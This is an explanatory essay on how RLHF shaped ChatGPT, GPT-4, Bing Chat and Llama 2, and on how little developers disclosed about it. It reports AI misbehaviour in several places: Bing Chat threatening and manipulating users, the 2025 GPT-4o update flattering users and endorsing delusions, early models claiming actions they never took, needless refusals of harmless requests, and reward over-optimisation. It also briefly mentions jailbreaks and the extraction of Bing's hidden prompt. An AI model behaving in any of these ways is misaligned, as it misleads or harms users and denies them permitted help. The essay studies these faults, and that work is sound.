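| What comparisons did they make? | Rankings of alternative replies within labelers' own conversations | The number of rankings, the subjects, and how often labelers agreed |
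| How did OpenAI build and test the reward model? | It trained more than one, on those rankings | Their size, starting point and accuracy, and any tests for bias |
| How did it optimise the policy? | PPO, over several rounds | The KL penalty, the length of training, and whether it mixed in pretraining text |
| Is the model in use the one in the document? | The post describes the version at launch | Which GPT-3.5 model it started from, and what later updates changed |

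The post contains no test results either. It credits RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" in earlier models. This is a generous reading of the InstructGPT results, in which models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone did about as well as the RLHF models on toxicity and made up facts less often.

OpenAI did run some tests on ChatGPT. In March 2023, MIT Technology Review published *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), a collection of interviews with four of the people who built it. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that in "our limited evaluations" before launch, the models had seemed "a bit more factual and safe" than others. As part of the safety testing, everybody at the company tried to make the model misbehave, and outside groups did the same. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that GPT-3.5 also produced all the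 kinds of unwanted output they found.

By the time of those interviews, OpenAI had already updated ChatGPT several times, so people were no longer using the version described in the blog post. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said in an interview printed by The Post-Journal (2023) that the bottleneck had been getting more data from people, and that the company released the preview to gather feedback for improving the model. Agarwal told Heaven that when the team found jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, it added them to the training and testing data.

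The starting model is uncertain too. OpenAI's model index listed a GPT-3.5 base model, another trained with FeedME and a third trained with PPO, but OpenAI didn't specify in the launch post which of them, if any, became ChatGPT. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, told Heaven that ChatGPT came from "the same language model as InstructGPT". The InstructGPT models in the research paper were based on GPT-3, so Fedus probably meant the later models on OpenAI's API, which were also called InstructGPT.

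### InstructGPT's figures under ChatGPT's name

People who wanted figures on ChatGPT's training found them in the InstructGPT paper. In an explainer, the speech-recognition company AssemblyAI acknowledged that OpenAI had released no exact figures and that most of the explainer's account came from the older paper. AssemblyAI still wrote that ChatGPT's training used 12,000 to 15,000 written examples ("presumably"), 4 to 9 outputs per prompt and 30,000 to 40,000 prompts. These are InstructGPT's figures, some of them rounded. The explainer leaves out the main change OpenAI had announced, which was that labelers played both sides of a conversation.

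AssemblyAI also guesses that the starting model was text-davinci-003, which it describes as fine-tuned mostly on programming code. That description fits code-davinci-002 better. OpenAI had released text-davinci-003 two days before ChatGPT and listed it as trained with PPO.

The engineer and writer Chip Huyen (2023) was more careful, and attached InstructGPT's name to each number she took from it. But the diagrams in her guide are captioned "3 phases of ChatGPT development", so a hurried reader could easily conclude that 40 labelers and 13,000 examples produced ChatGPT. The guide also gives 50,000 prompts for the reward model, more than the 33,207 in InstructGPT's training set, probably because it counts prompts that OpenAI held back for testing.

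The figure of 40 labelers, at least, was wrong for ChatGPT. OpenAI hired hundreds of people in the months before launch, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice*, published in 2023. They used an early version of the chatbot, showed it how to respond to particular questions, rated its answers and corrected its mistakes. A team that large is harder to train and supervise than InstructGPT's, which OpenAI had deliberately kept small. Nobody outside the company could check whether the ChatGPT labelers agreed with each other as often as the InstructGPT labelers had.

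### Long answers and stock phrases

OpenAI acknowledged at launch that ChatGPT was "often excessively verbose" and repeated certain phrases, such as the reminder that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The company attributed this to over-optimisation in training and to labelers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

The first cause is that labelers reasonably prefer longer answers. An answer that covers four possible explanations for a fault is more likely to include the right one than an answer that covers two. From thousands of such choices, the reward model learns to associate length with quality. The policy can then raise its score on almost any prompt by adding a paragraph or a closing summary, which requires no knowledge of the subject. ChatGPT probably didn't learn this habit from the older InstructGPT data, since the typical example answer there was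 a sentence or two long.

Schulman gave another reason in May 2024, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. OpenAI tended to train on one message at a time rather than the whole exchange. A clarifying question, or a short reply that invites a follow-up, looks incomplete next to an answer that covers every possibility, even if it would have led to a better conversation. This also helps explain why ChatGPT usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking, which the launch post described as a limitation. OpenAI's Jan Leike told Heaven that the company had wanted the model to ask.

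Schulman also thought the right length might depend on how fast the text appears. Someone watching an answer arrive word by word wants the model to get to the point, but may not mind skimming some boilerplate if the whole answer appears at once. ChatGPT's users in 2022 saw answers arrive word by word, while a labeler who reads finished answers side by side sees each one all at once.

The stock phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" has a similar history. Leike said that nobody had explicitly put it into the model. It emerged during training, and labelers ranked it highly. Their criteria included truthfulness, and Agarwal said that they also began to prefer what they considered good practice, such as not pretending to be something you're not. The phrase is honest and harmless in a single answer, but a labeler who ranks alternative answers to one message doesn't see it repeated across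 conversations, so the rankings don't penalize the repetition. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to use the phrase wherever the reward model scores it slightly higher.

Schulman was less sure what explained the general style of chat assistants. He told Patel that people do like bullet points and big "info dumps", so some of what critics call a quirk of training may be what most users want. He also suggested that some labelers might paste their tasks into a favourite chatbot and copy the result back, which would spread one model's habits to others. He was describing the industry in 2024, when chatbots were common. Before ChatGPT's launch, labelers would have had fewer to copy from, although OpenAI was itself giving them suggestions from a model.

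### The true score rises and then falls

OpenAI cited two papers for the over-optimisation part of its explanation. One was the summarisation study that produced "pls halp". The other was Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had published six weeks before the launch. The launch post credits Schulman and Hilton, among others.

Finding where over-optimisation sets in requires measuring real quality at many points during training, and paying people to judge every point is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a model instead of human judges. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, as the truth. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train other reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised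 a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

The proxy's score kept rising throughout. The gold score rose with it at first, then levelled off and fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, a and b are constants fitted to the results for each proxy, and the starting model's score is set to 0. The term with b bends the curve down. Without it, the gain would grow in proportion to d, the square-root pattern that Anthropic had seen for much of its own training.

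If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the gold score peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7, a KL divergence of 7.4. It falls back to 0 when d reaches 7.4, a divergence of about 55, and beyond that the policy is worse than the model it started from. Other constants move the peak, but the policy always loses its whole gain by the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The decline can't be detected from the proxy's score, which is still rising.

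Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed a higher peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. In these experiments, the KL penalty, the standard remedy for over-optimisation, raised the proxy's score at a given distance from the starting model but not the gold score. It acted much like stopping the training early. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

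A gold model makes the experiment affordable, but it also excludes one of the two causes that OpenAI gave for ChatGPT's long answers, the labelers' preference for them. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model it imitates. If the gold model scores longer answers higher, the experiment counts the extra length as a real improvement. OpenAI could reduce over-optimisation by collecting more rankings from the same labelers, because the proxy would then match their preferences more closely. To correct their preference for long answers, it would have to change their instructions or how it used their rankings.

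OpenAI released neither the KL divergence nor any scores, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT went past the peak, or how far. The several rounds of training should have helped if each one included new rankings of the latest model's replies.

### Confident errors and needless refusals

OpenAI gave three reasons why ChatGPT's factual errors were hard to fix, and they affect different steps of the training.

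Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up even when every example is correct. The right answer for a model depends on what it learned in pretraining, but labelers write from their own knowledge. Suppose a labeler looks up a small bridge and writes that it opened in 1931. If that fact was in the model's pretraining text, the example teaches the model to share what it has learned. If not, the example teaches it to give a definite year when asked about an obscure bridge, and it will do the same for the next bridge. Conversely, a labeler who honestly writes "I'm not sure" about something the model did learn teaches it to withhold answers it could give.

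Reinforcement learning could correct this in principle, because the model is trained on its own answers and could learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. That requires a way to tell which answers are correct, and the launch post says that "there's currently no source of truth" during this step. The reward model's scores reflect what labelers found convincing, and a convincing answer could easily be false. Anthropic's labelers, for example, had often preferred replies with invented web links.

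A small calculation shows how undetected errors encourage guessing. Suppose that a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −w if labelers would catch the mistake but 1 if they wouldn't. A model that has a probability p of being right, and whose mistakes labelers would catch a share c of the time, can expect this score from answering:

p + (1 − p) × [(1 − c) − c × w]

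Suppose the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and w is 1. If labelers catch every mistake, answering scores −0.4 on average, and training pushes the model towards "I don't know". If they catch only 40% of mistakes, answering scores 0.44 on average, and training pushes the same model, with the same knowledge, towards a confident guess.

OpenAI's remaining reason is that training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions that it can answer correctly. Punishing mistakes more heavily can have this effect. In the example, if w is raised to 5 and labelers catch every mistake, the expected reward for answering with an 80% chance of being right is −0.2, so the model learns to say nothing.

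The calculation assumes that a model can tell a 30% question from an 80% one. Schulman told Patel that models do have some sense of what they know, and that this is why they don't make things up even more often. ChatGPT's sense of what it knew was unreliable. According to the launch post, the model could claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly after the question was slightly reworded. Its knowledge hadn't changed, so the original wording had triggered the "I don't know".

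Caution about harmful requests came from the same comparisons. InstructGPT's researchers had hesitated to train refusals, partly because the model might start turning down innocent requests. According to Heaven's interviews, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to give a refusal message when a user asked for something it was not supposed to do. Agarwal said that, through training on human preferences, it "just automatically learned refusal behavior". Because it learned this automatically, no one wrote down where refusals should stop. A reward model trained on rankings that favour refusing dangerous requests will also score refusals of similar but harmless requests somewhat higher, unless labelers have ranked enough refusals of harmless requests at the bottom. OpenAI did not say how many such rankings it had, or how often ChatGPT refused by mistake.

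Schulman recalled that early versions of the model claimed to have sent emails or called an Uber when they could do neither. OpenAI added a small set of examples, about 30 as he remembered it, in which the assistant explained that it lacked the ability. The model then correctly disclaimed many other abilities that the examples had never mentioned. If about 30 examples can have such a broad effect, a few badly chosen ones could presumably teach a model to refuse things it can do.

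### What the makers said about the data

ChatGPT's developers disagreed slightly about how much was new. Murati described it as a few changes on top of the base model, adapted to dialogue. Leike told Heaven that it was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors, and Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed little difference. Fedus, however, said that the conversational data turned out to have a big positive effect.

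Schulman gave a reason in a 2024 interview. Labelers for the earlier instruction models essentially had to complete a text in a nice or helpful way, which he called a poorly defined task that confused both the model and the people. With chat, labelers already had an idea of how a helpful robot should behave. Their examples and rankings presumably became more consistent, and Schulman said the model's personality became more coherent. Comparing labeler agreement rates for the two kinds of data would test whether consistency improved, but OpenAI has not published them.

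Schulman also said that the chat project grew out of WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web. For a while it was a side project, and the company's main reinforcement learning effort went into the instruction models that customers were using. Eventually the team mixed the instruction and chat datasets to get the best of both, which matches the launch post. Patel asked whether an outsider could have built ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought they could have come fairly close if GPT-3.5 had been available there, but not with a single round of training on human-written answers. He thought they would have needed several rounds, with either reinforcement learning or people editing the model's own outputs.

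Schulman told Heaven that he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics, and that OpenAI could have made better decisions when collecting its training data, but he did not say which ones. In January 2025, after moving to Anthropic, Schulman spoke about ChatGPT's post-training at Stanford with Barret Zoph, a former OpenAI vice president who had worked on it. The abstract of Stanford HAI's *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training* (2025) lists conversational fine-tuning, alignment problems and large-scale deployment among the topics but gives no figures on labelers or comparisons.

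### The labelers, and the workers in Kenya

Schulman suggested to Patel in 2024 that a typical labeler was like the people who do remote odd jobs on Upwork. He said the group was international, with those working on science and technical tasks more likely to be in India or other lower- and middle-income countries, and those working on English writing more often in the United States. Some, he added, were at least as good at the tasks as OpenAI's researchers, and much more careful. He was describing the workforce of 2024, so his account is only a rough guide to the hundreds of people hired before the launch. The best public evidence on pay is The News International's story about contractors who earned $15 an hour or more.

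Accounts of ChatGPT's training often cite a much lower pay figure, which was for different work. In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling text for OpenAI. Much of the text described sexual abuse, violence or hate, and some workers said reading it had left lasting mental scars. They sorted passages into categories of harmful content and did not write or rank the assistant's answers.

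OpenAI used their labels to build a detector for toxic text, and told TIME that the tool eventually became part of ChatGPT. Such a detector is separate from the model. It can block a message or warn the user without changing how the model writes, or it can remove toxic passages from the data before training. ChatGPT launched with such a filter, the Moderation API, which OpenAI expected to block some harmless messages and miss some harmful ones. A message the filter blocked in 2022 is therefore not evidence of what RLHF had taught the model.

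## GPT-4, Bing Chat and Llama 2: what was published in 2023

OpenAI outlined ChatGPT's training in its launch post but disclosed less about the training of GPT-4, which it released on March 14, 2023. The 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI fine-tuned the model with RLHF and cites the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. It says on its second page that it contains "no further details" about the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method.

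### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

The report gives two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, expanded on them the next day in an interview with The Verge (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He put competition first, saying that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He called safety "not yet as salient a reason", but expected that to change as models made it easier to cause great harm.

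OpenAI had promised at its founding in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others. Asked why that had changed, Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AI made no sense if it was going to become unbelievably potent.

Safety is a much better reason to withhold a model's weights than to withhold the records of its human feedback. It's hard to see how knowing the number of labelers, or how often they agreed, would help anyone do harm. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had drawn this distinction a year earlier when they released their comparisons. Competition is a better reason to keep such records private, because instructions and comparisons are expensive to produce and a rival could copy them.

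Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic told Vincent that people can't judge where a model will fail without knowing what it was trained on. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have seen snow. William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, accepted OpenAI's right to keep business secrets but thought its secrecy set a "bad precedent", since outside researchers could not suggest fixes. Others suspected that OpenAI feared copyright claims. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld details of it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

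He did see "merit" in the argument that open models help people develop safeguards, and OpenAI gave some research institutions access to its systems for that reason. This access partly answers Falcon's objection but does little to address Schmidt's, because researchers who can only query a model still don't know what went into it. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but that individual companies shouldn't make these decisions.

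OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later sounded less certain than Sutskever. In January 2025, a Reddit user asked whether the company would release some model weights and publish more research. According to VICE, Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not everyone there agreed and it was not the company's highest priority.

### What the GPT-4 documents did reveal

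The GPT-4 report declines to describe the training method, but about 60 pages later, the system card included with it describes the same three steps as the InstructGPT paper, ending with PPO. OpenAI says that labelers received a "market wage" and could opt out of unpleasant tasks. The credits name a reward model lead, but the documents don't give the reward model's size, the number of labelers or comparisons, or the strength of the KL penalty.

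GPT-4 itself, rather than people, produced some of the comparisons. To reduce cases where the model added information that was not in a supplied text, OpenAI had it answer a prompt, list any information it had invented and rewrite the answer without it. GPT-4 then checked the new answer. If it found nothing invented, the two answers became a comparison, with the corrected one presumably preferred. Otherwise, the process repeated up to five times. OpenAI mixed these comparisons into the reward model's training data but did not say what share they made up. To reduce factual errors more generally, it collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as wrong and had people compare alternatives.

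The report also compares the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, a test that only OpenAI could run. The average hardly moved, but single exams did:

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (mathematics) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| SAT Writing | 44 | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
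| Average of all 28 | | 73.7% | 74.0% |

RLHF raised 13 of the exam scores and lowered 15. Most of these changes are probably noise, since the drop in microeconomics comes from four questions and the gain on the AMC 12 from three. OpenAI concludes that the model's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining, and the averages support this. But the prompts included worked examples, which help a base model do what is asked. The comparison also omits essays and other free responses, because OpenAI thought its way of collecting them would favour the model trained to follow instructions.

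By contrast, GPT-4's large improvement on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, came after RLHF. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5. InstructGPT's score had also risen only with reinforcement learning.

### The loss of calibration

RLHF came with a cost that the exam averages don't show. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. OpenAI measured this on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and took the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A to D as its confidence. A standard way to summarise the mismatch is the expected calibration error:

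error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here b is a group of answers with similar confidence, n_b is the number of answers in that group and n is the total number of answers. The error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 (0.7 percentage points) in the base model to 0.074 (7.4 percentage points) after post-training.

OpenAI doesn't explain the change, but a likely reason is that reinforcement learning, unlike next-token prediction, doesn't reward probabilities that match how often answers are correct. Suppose the base model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and A is correct on 70% of such questions. If the reward model scores A higher by 0.2 and β is 0.1, the idealised formula for the final policy multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.2/0.1), or 7.4. The model then gives A a probability of nearly 95%, though A is still correct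 only 70% of the time.

The measurement covers all of post-training, including supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from reinforcement learning. It also covers only the probabilities the model assigns to one-letter answers, not expressions of confidence such as "I'm fairly sure" in a reply. Developers could still use those probabilities to flag doubtful answers automatically, but post-training made them less reliable.

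### Rule-based reward models

OpenAI found that, with RLHF alone, GPT-4 still answered some harmful requests and refused some innocent ones. An early version refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, which it classed with "illegal or harmful products". The GPT-4 Technical Report attributes such faults to instructions for labelers that did not cover the case in enough detail.

The company's remedy was to add a second source of reward, the rule-based reward model. This is GPT-4 itself acting as a grader, with no further training. It reads the user's prompt, the policy's answer and a rubric written by people, then picks the option that fits:

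- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- an answer containing disallowed content
- a safe answer that does not refuse

The policy earns extra reward for refusing prompts that OpenAI knows to be harmful and for answering prompts known to be safe. PPO trains the policy on this reward together with the ordinary reward model's score. OpenAI weighted the extra reward to override the reward model's "undesired preferences", and rewrote some of the comparisons that conflicted with the rules.

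To teach GPT-4 which requests it should not refuse, OpenAI also had its models rewrite harmful requests into very similar harmless ones, and used the grader to check that GPT-4 did not refuse them. ChatGPT's launch post did not mention this method. When asked about cheap cigarettes, the final GPT-4 warns about smoking and then lists places to buy them, including duty-free shops.

OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed company policy on sensitive requests, such as medical questions, 29% more often. The two models also differ in pretraining and in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the rule-based rewards.

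The full account of a related method came more than a year later. OpenAI described it on its website in July 2024, and the paper by Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, is from that November. Instead of asking a grader to choose among several descriptions, the newer method asks it many yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer contains a short apology or judges the user. The total reward is

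total reward = r + Σ wᵢ φᵢ

where r is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φᵢ is usually the grader's probability that statement i is true of the answer, and wᵢ is that statement's weight. The researchers fitted the weights on answers that a model had written to order, some perfect and some with known faults, so that the total reward would rank them correctly.

In an invented example, a user asks for bomb-making instructions. The helpfulness model scores the instructions 2.0, a lecturing refusal 0 and a brief refusal −0.5. The weights are +2 for refusing, −1 for judging the user and −3 for disallowed content, and the grader assigns a probability of 1 to each of its answers. The totals are −1.0 for the instructions, 1.0 for the lecture and 1.5 for the brief refusal. If the weights were a tenth as large, the instructions would score highest, at 1.7, because their helpfulness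 score would outweigh the penalty. DeepMind's re-ranking formula for Sparrow had this weakness.

Mu and colleagues combined safety and usefulness into a single F1 score, which is high only if a model avoids both unsafe answers and refusals of safe requests. Their method scored 97.1, compared with 95.8 for a model trained only to be helpful and 91.7 for one trained on human safety judgements. The human judgements had made the model safe but much too ready to refuse. In one experiment, some labelers had favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which does not help people in other regions.

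The method needs far fewer human labels than Sparrow's rules did. The researchers labelled only 518 answers to check the grader's questions. But the method needs a capable grader. The largest model they tried judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%.

Mu and colleagues released their code and grading prompts, so outsiders can examine this version of the method. But the experiments use a simplified policy that covers only four kinds of content, and they don't show which rules or weights OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Under the simplified policy, the model should respond to a seriously harmful request with a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. Anthropic had wanted its assistant to explain the harm, so developers who want refusals can still reward different kinds.

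### Bing Chat

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on February 7, five weeks before GPT-4's release. Within days, people were posting conversations in which it threatened, accused or tried to seduce them. In an exchange reproduced in thezvi's *AI #1*, it told Marvin von Hagen, who had published its hidden instructions, "My rules are more important than not harming you". It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him, and argued when he said he loved his wife.

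At least one warning came earlier, in November 2022, when a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had said "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not verify the exchange, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. This confirmation does not establish which model produced the reply. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, later wrote that Sydney had started on one of Microsoft's own models and gradually moved to OpenAI's.

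Microsoft published no training paper, so outsiders had to infer how Bing Chat was trained from its conversations. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a LessWrong post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, collected examples and called the fine-tuning surprisingly bad. Hubinger's "scary hypothesis" was that Bing ran on a larger model than ChatGPT, and that this kind of behaviour is harder to train out of larger models.

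In the comments on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the writer Gwern proposed instead that Microsoft had an early GPT-4 without OpenAI's RLHF and quickly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues. Gwern cited as evidence the rush to launch, the chatbot's tendency to repeat itself, as base models do, and a talk by Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering at Microsoft. Bird described fine-tuning, simulated hostile conversations and automatic classifiers at some length, but did not mention a reward model or reinforcement learning.

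Another commenter thought Bing might be close to a base model because it argued so readily, and OpenAI's base models had not been sycophantic in tests. Gwern thought the evidence was ambiguous, because Bing was polite until someone started a quarrel.

Other explanations don't depend on RLHF. The hidden instructions told the chatbot to resist manipulation, which could have made it combative, although people disagreed about how much of the leaked text was real. Bing could also search the web, so it could retrieve articles about its own outbursts and produce similar replies. Parakhin blamed long conversations, in which the model confused the user's messages with its own. If the user had been arguing, the most likely continuation was more argument. Microsoft responded by limiting the number of turns.

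Microsoft has since confirmed part of Gwern's account. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft said that Bing had been running on an early version of it. The Wall Street Journal later reported, in a passage quoted in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing out a version without more training. Gwern took this as confirmation that Bing had no RLHF. That goes further than the evidence, because "more training" could mean a first round of RLHF, further rounds of it or something else.

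Two sources indicate that Microsoft did use RLHF, but neither makes clear whether this was before the February launch or after the trouble started. In March, Parakhin described an update as using "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". A later account based on interviews at Microsoft describes hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of answers from the company's version of GPT-4, and calls the method RLHF.

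Even if Bing Chat was trained without RLHF, that alone would not explain its hostility. LaMDA and text-davinci-002 were trained without reinforcement learning, and neither became known for threatening users. An explanation would also have to account for whatever Microsoft used instead, such as the dialogues it chose for fine-tuning, which it has not published.

### Llama 2

In July 2023, Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 base models and the chat models built from them, along with a long paper on how it trained them, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Meta had collected 1,418,091 comparisons and added about 1.5 million from public datasets, including Anthropic's. It used only 27,540 examples for supervised fine-tuning because it had found that a small number of good examples worked better than millions of poor ones.

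Labelers wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and recorded how much better their choice was, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta used this rating in the reward model's loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l − m)

Here r_w and r_l are again the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and m is a margin that is larger for clearer preferences. If the preferred answer scores 1 higher, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when the labeler saw a big difference. InstructGPT's loss had no margin, so it treated narrow and clear preferences the same way.

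Because helpfulness and safety can conflict, Meta trained a separate reward model for each. The safety score became the reward if the prompt might lead to unsafe answers or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness score was used. An answer scoring 0.10 for safety and 0.90 for helpfulness therefore earned 0.10. On Meta's test data, the 0.15 threshold flagged 55% of the unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

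Meta also disclosed that both answers were unsafe in 35% of its safety comparisons, so the "preferred" answer in those pairs was only the less bad of the two. Anthropic had not disclosed the same weakness in its data, and outside auditors found it. Meta's safety reward model was also trained on Anthropic's harm comparisons, in which many of the "harmless" replies were failures to understand the question, according to Chehbouni and colleagues. The Llama 2 paper doesn't isolate the effect of including those comparisons.

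The Llama 2 chat models went through five versions, with new comparisons arriving every week. Meta calls all five RLHF, but the earlier ones used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers and then learns to imitate the one with the highest reward. This is closer to OpenAI's FeedME, except that a reward model selects the answers instead of labelers. Meta added PPO later. For rejection sampling, the smaller models imitated answers written by the largest one, so some of their habits may come from it.

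Meta kept its own human preference comparisons and both reward models private. It described the pretraining text only as a new mix of publicly available data, without listing the sources, and held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to test that model's safety. The licence forbids using Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models, and very large companies need Meta's permission to use the model. Outsiders can compare the chat model with its base model, which is impossible for GPT-4 or Bing Chat, but they can't repeat its training without Meta's preference comparisons.

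### How open the open projects were

Smaller projects had been trying to build open alternatives to ChatGPT since its launch. In *Opening up ChatGPT*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) rated 15 of them in June, a month before Llama 2 was released. They marked each project as open, partly open or closed on 13 features, including code, weights, data and documentation. Most projects shared their code, but "at best half" shared the data from the human feedback step, and none had a peer-reviewed paper.

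The true share of projects that published human comparisons was probably lower, because the survey uses "RLHF" loosely. One of its two highest-rated projects, built on the BLOOMZ and mT0 models, used supervised fine-tuning on collections of existing language tasks. The other, Open Assistant, did publish conversations and rankings from volunteers. Several projects relied on text generated by OpenAI's models. The Baize dataset, for example, consists of ChatGPT's conversations with itself, so any model trained on it is indirectly shaped by the work of OpenAI's labelers, which no one can inspect.

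Liesenfeld and colleagues thought even the less open projects were far more open than ChatGPT, and accused OpenAI of giving the "absolute minimum of technical documentation" for GPT-4. This criticism is too harsh on the system card, which explains the rule-based rewards in some detail, but fair about the human feedback, for which OpenAI gave no figures. In a 2024 follow-up, *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse looked at more than 45 systems, including image generators. Many that called themselves open source had released little more than their weights, and many developers still withheld information about training and fine-tuning data.

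## What outsiders can check without the training records

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the chatbot was flattering users. People noticed the flattery without knowing anything about the training, but they learned its likely cause only when OpenAI described what it had changed. Outsiders have the same difficulty checking many of the claims developers make about their models.

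### The flattering update

The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had put into ChatGPT a year earlier. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25 without announcing it, because it expected the change to be subtle. Users soon reported that the chatbot agreed with almost anything, including what VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) called "outright delusions and destructive ideas". Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

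In a short post on April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on "short-term feedback" and said it used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, to teach its models. A reader would have taken the ratings for a routine part of training. Three days later, in the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI disclosed that the GPT‑4o update had introduced an additional reward signal based on those ratings. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who had criticised the April post as "relatively thin", compared the May one to a good report on a system outage.

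By then OpenAI's reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, covering such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI did not publish the formula, but the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

total reward = Σ wᵢ rᵢ

where rᵢ is the score from signal i and wᵢ is the weight that the developer gives it. In an invented example, the main signal scores a candid reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and the signal from users' ratings scores the flattering reply 0.6 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid reply leads by 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.20. With equal weights of 0.5, the flattering reply leads by 0.10. The main signal scores the candid reply higher in both cases, but in the second it no longer decides the outcome.

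In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that something like this had happened, and that its changes together had weakened a primary signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Finding out which of the three mattered would mean training eight models, one for each combination of changes. If OpenAI ran that experiment, it did not publish the results.

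OpenAI's own checks had missed the problem, and no test in its launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the model. The trial with those users relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Users' thumbs ratings were also the source of the new reward, so the trial was poorly suited to catching a fault that users rate highly.

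Outsiders could establish that the updated model flattered users and how often. Sharma and colleagues had published suitable tests in 2023, such as checking whether a model praises a poem more when the user claims to like it. Anyone who ran them that weekend and again on Wednesday could have measured the difference. But the flattery would have looked much the same if OpenAI had changed its instructions to labelers, its fine-tuning examples or a line in the system prompt.

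Tests also could not show whether OpenAI had fixed the cause. Restoring the old model removed the faulty one but did not determine how OpenAI would train the next. In April the company said it was revising its use of feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In May it promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if the usual metrics looked good. OpenAI did not disclose whether the ratings would stay in the reward, or at what weight. A later model might pass every test for flattery because training no longer rewards it, or because training still rewards it but some other signal once again outweighs that reward.

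### Levels of access

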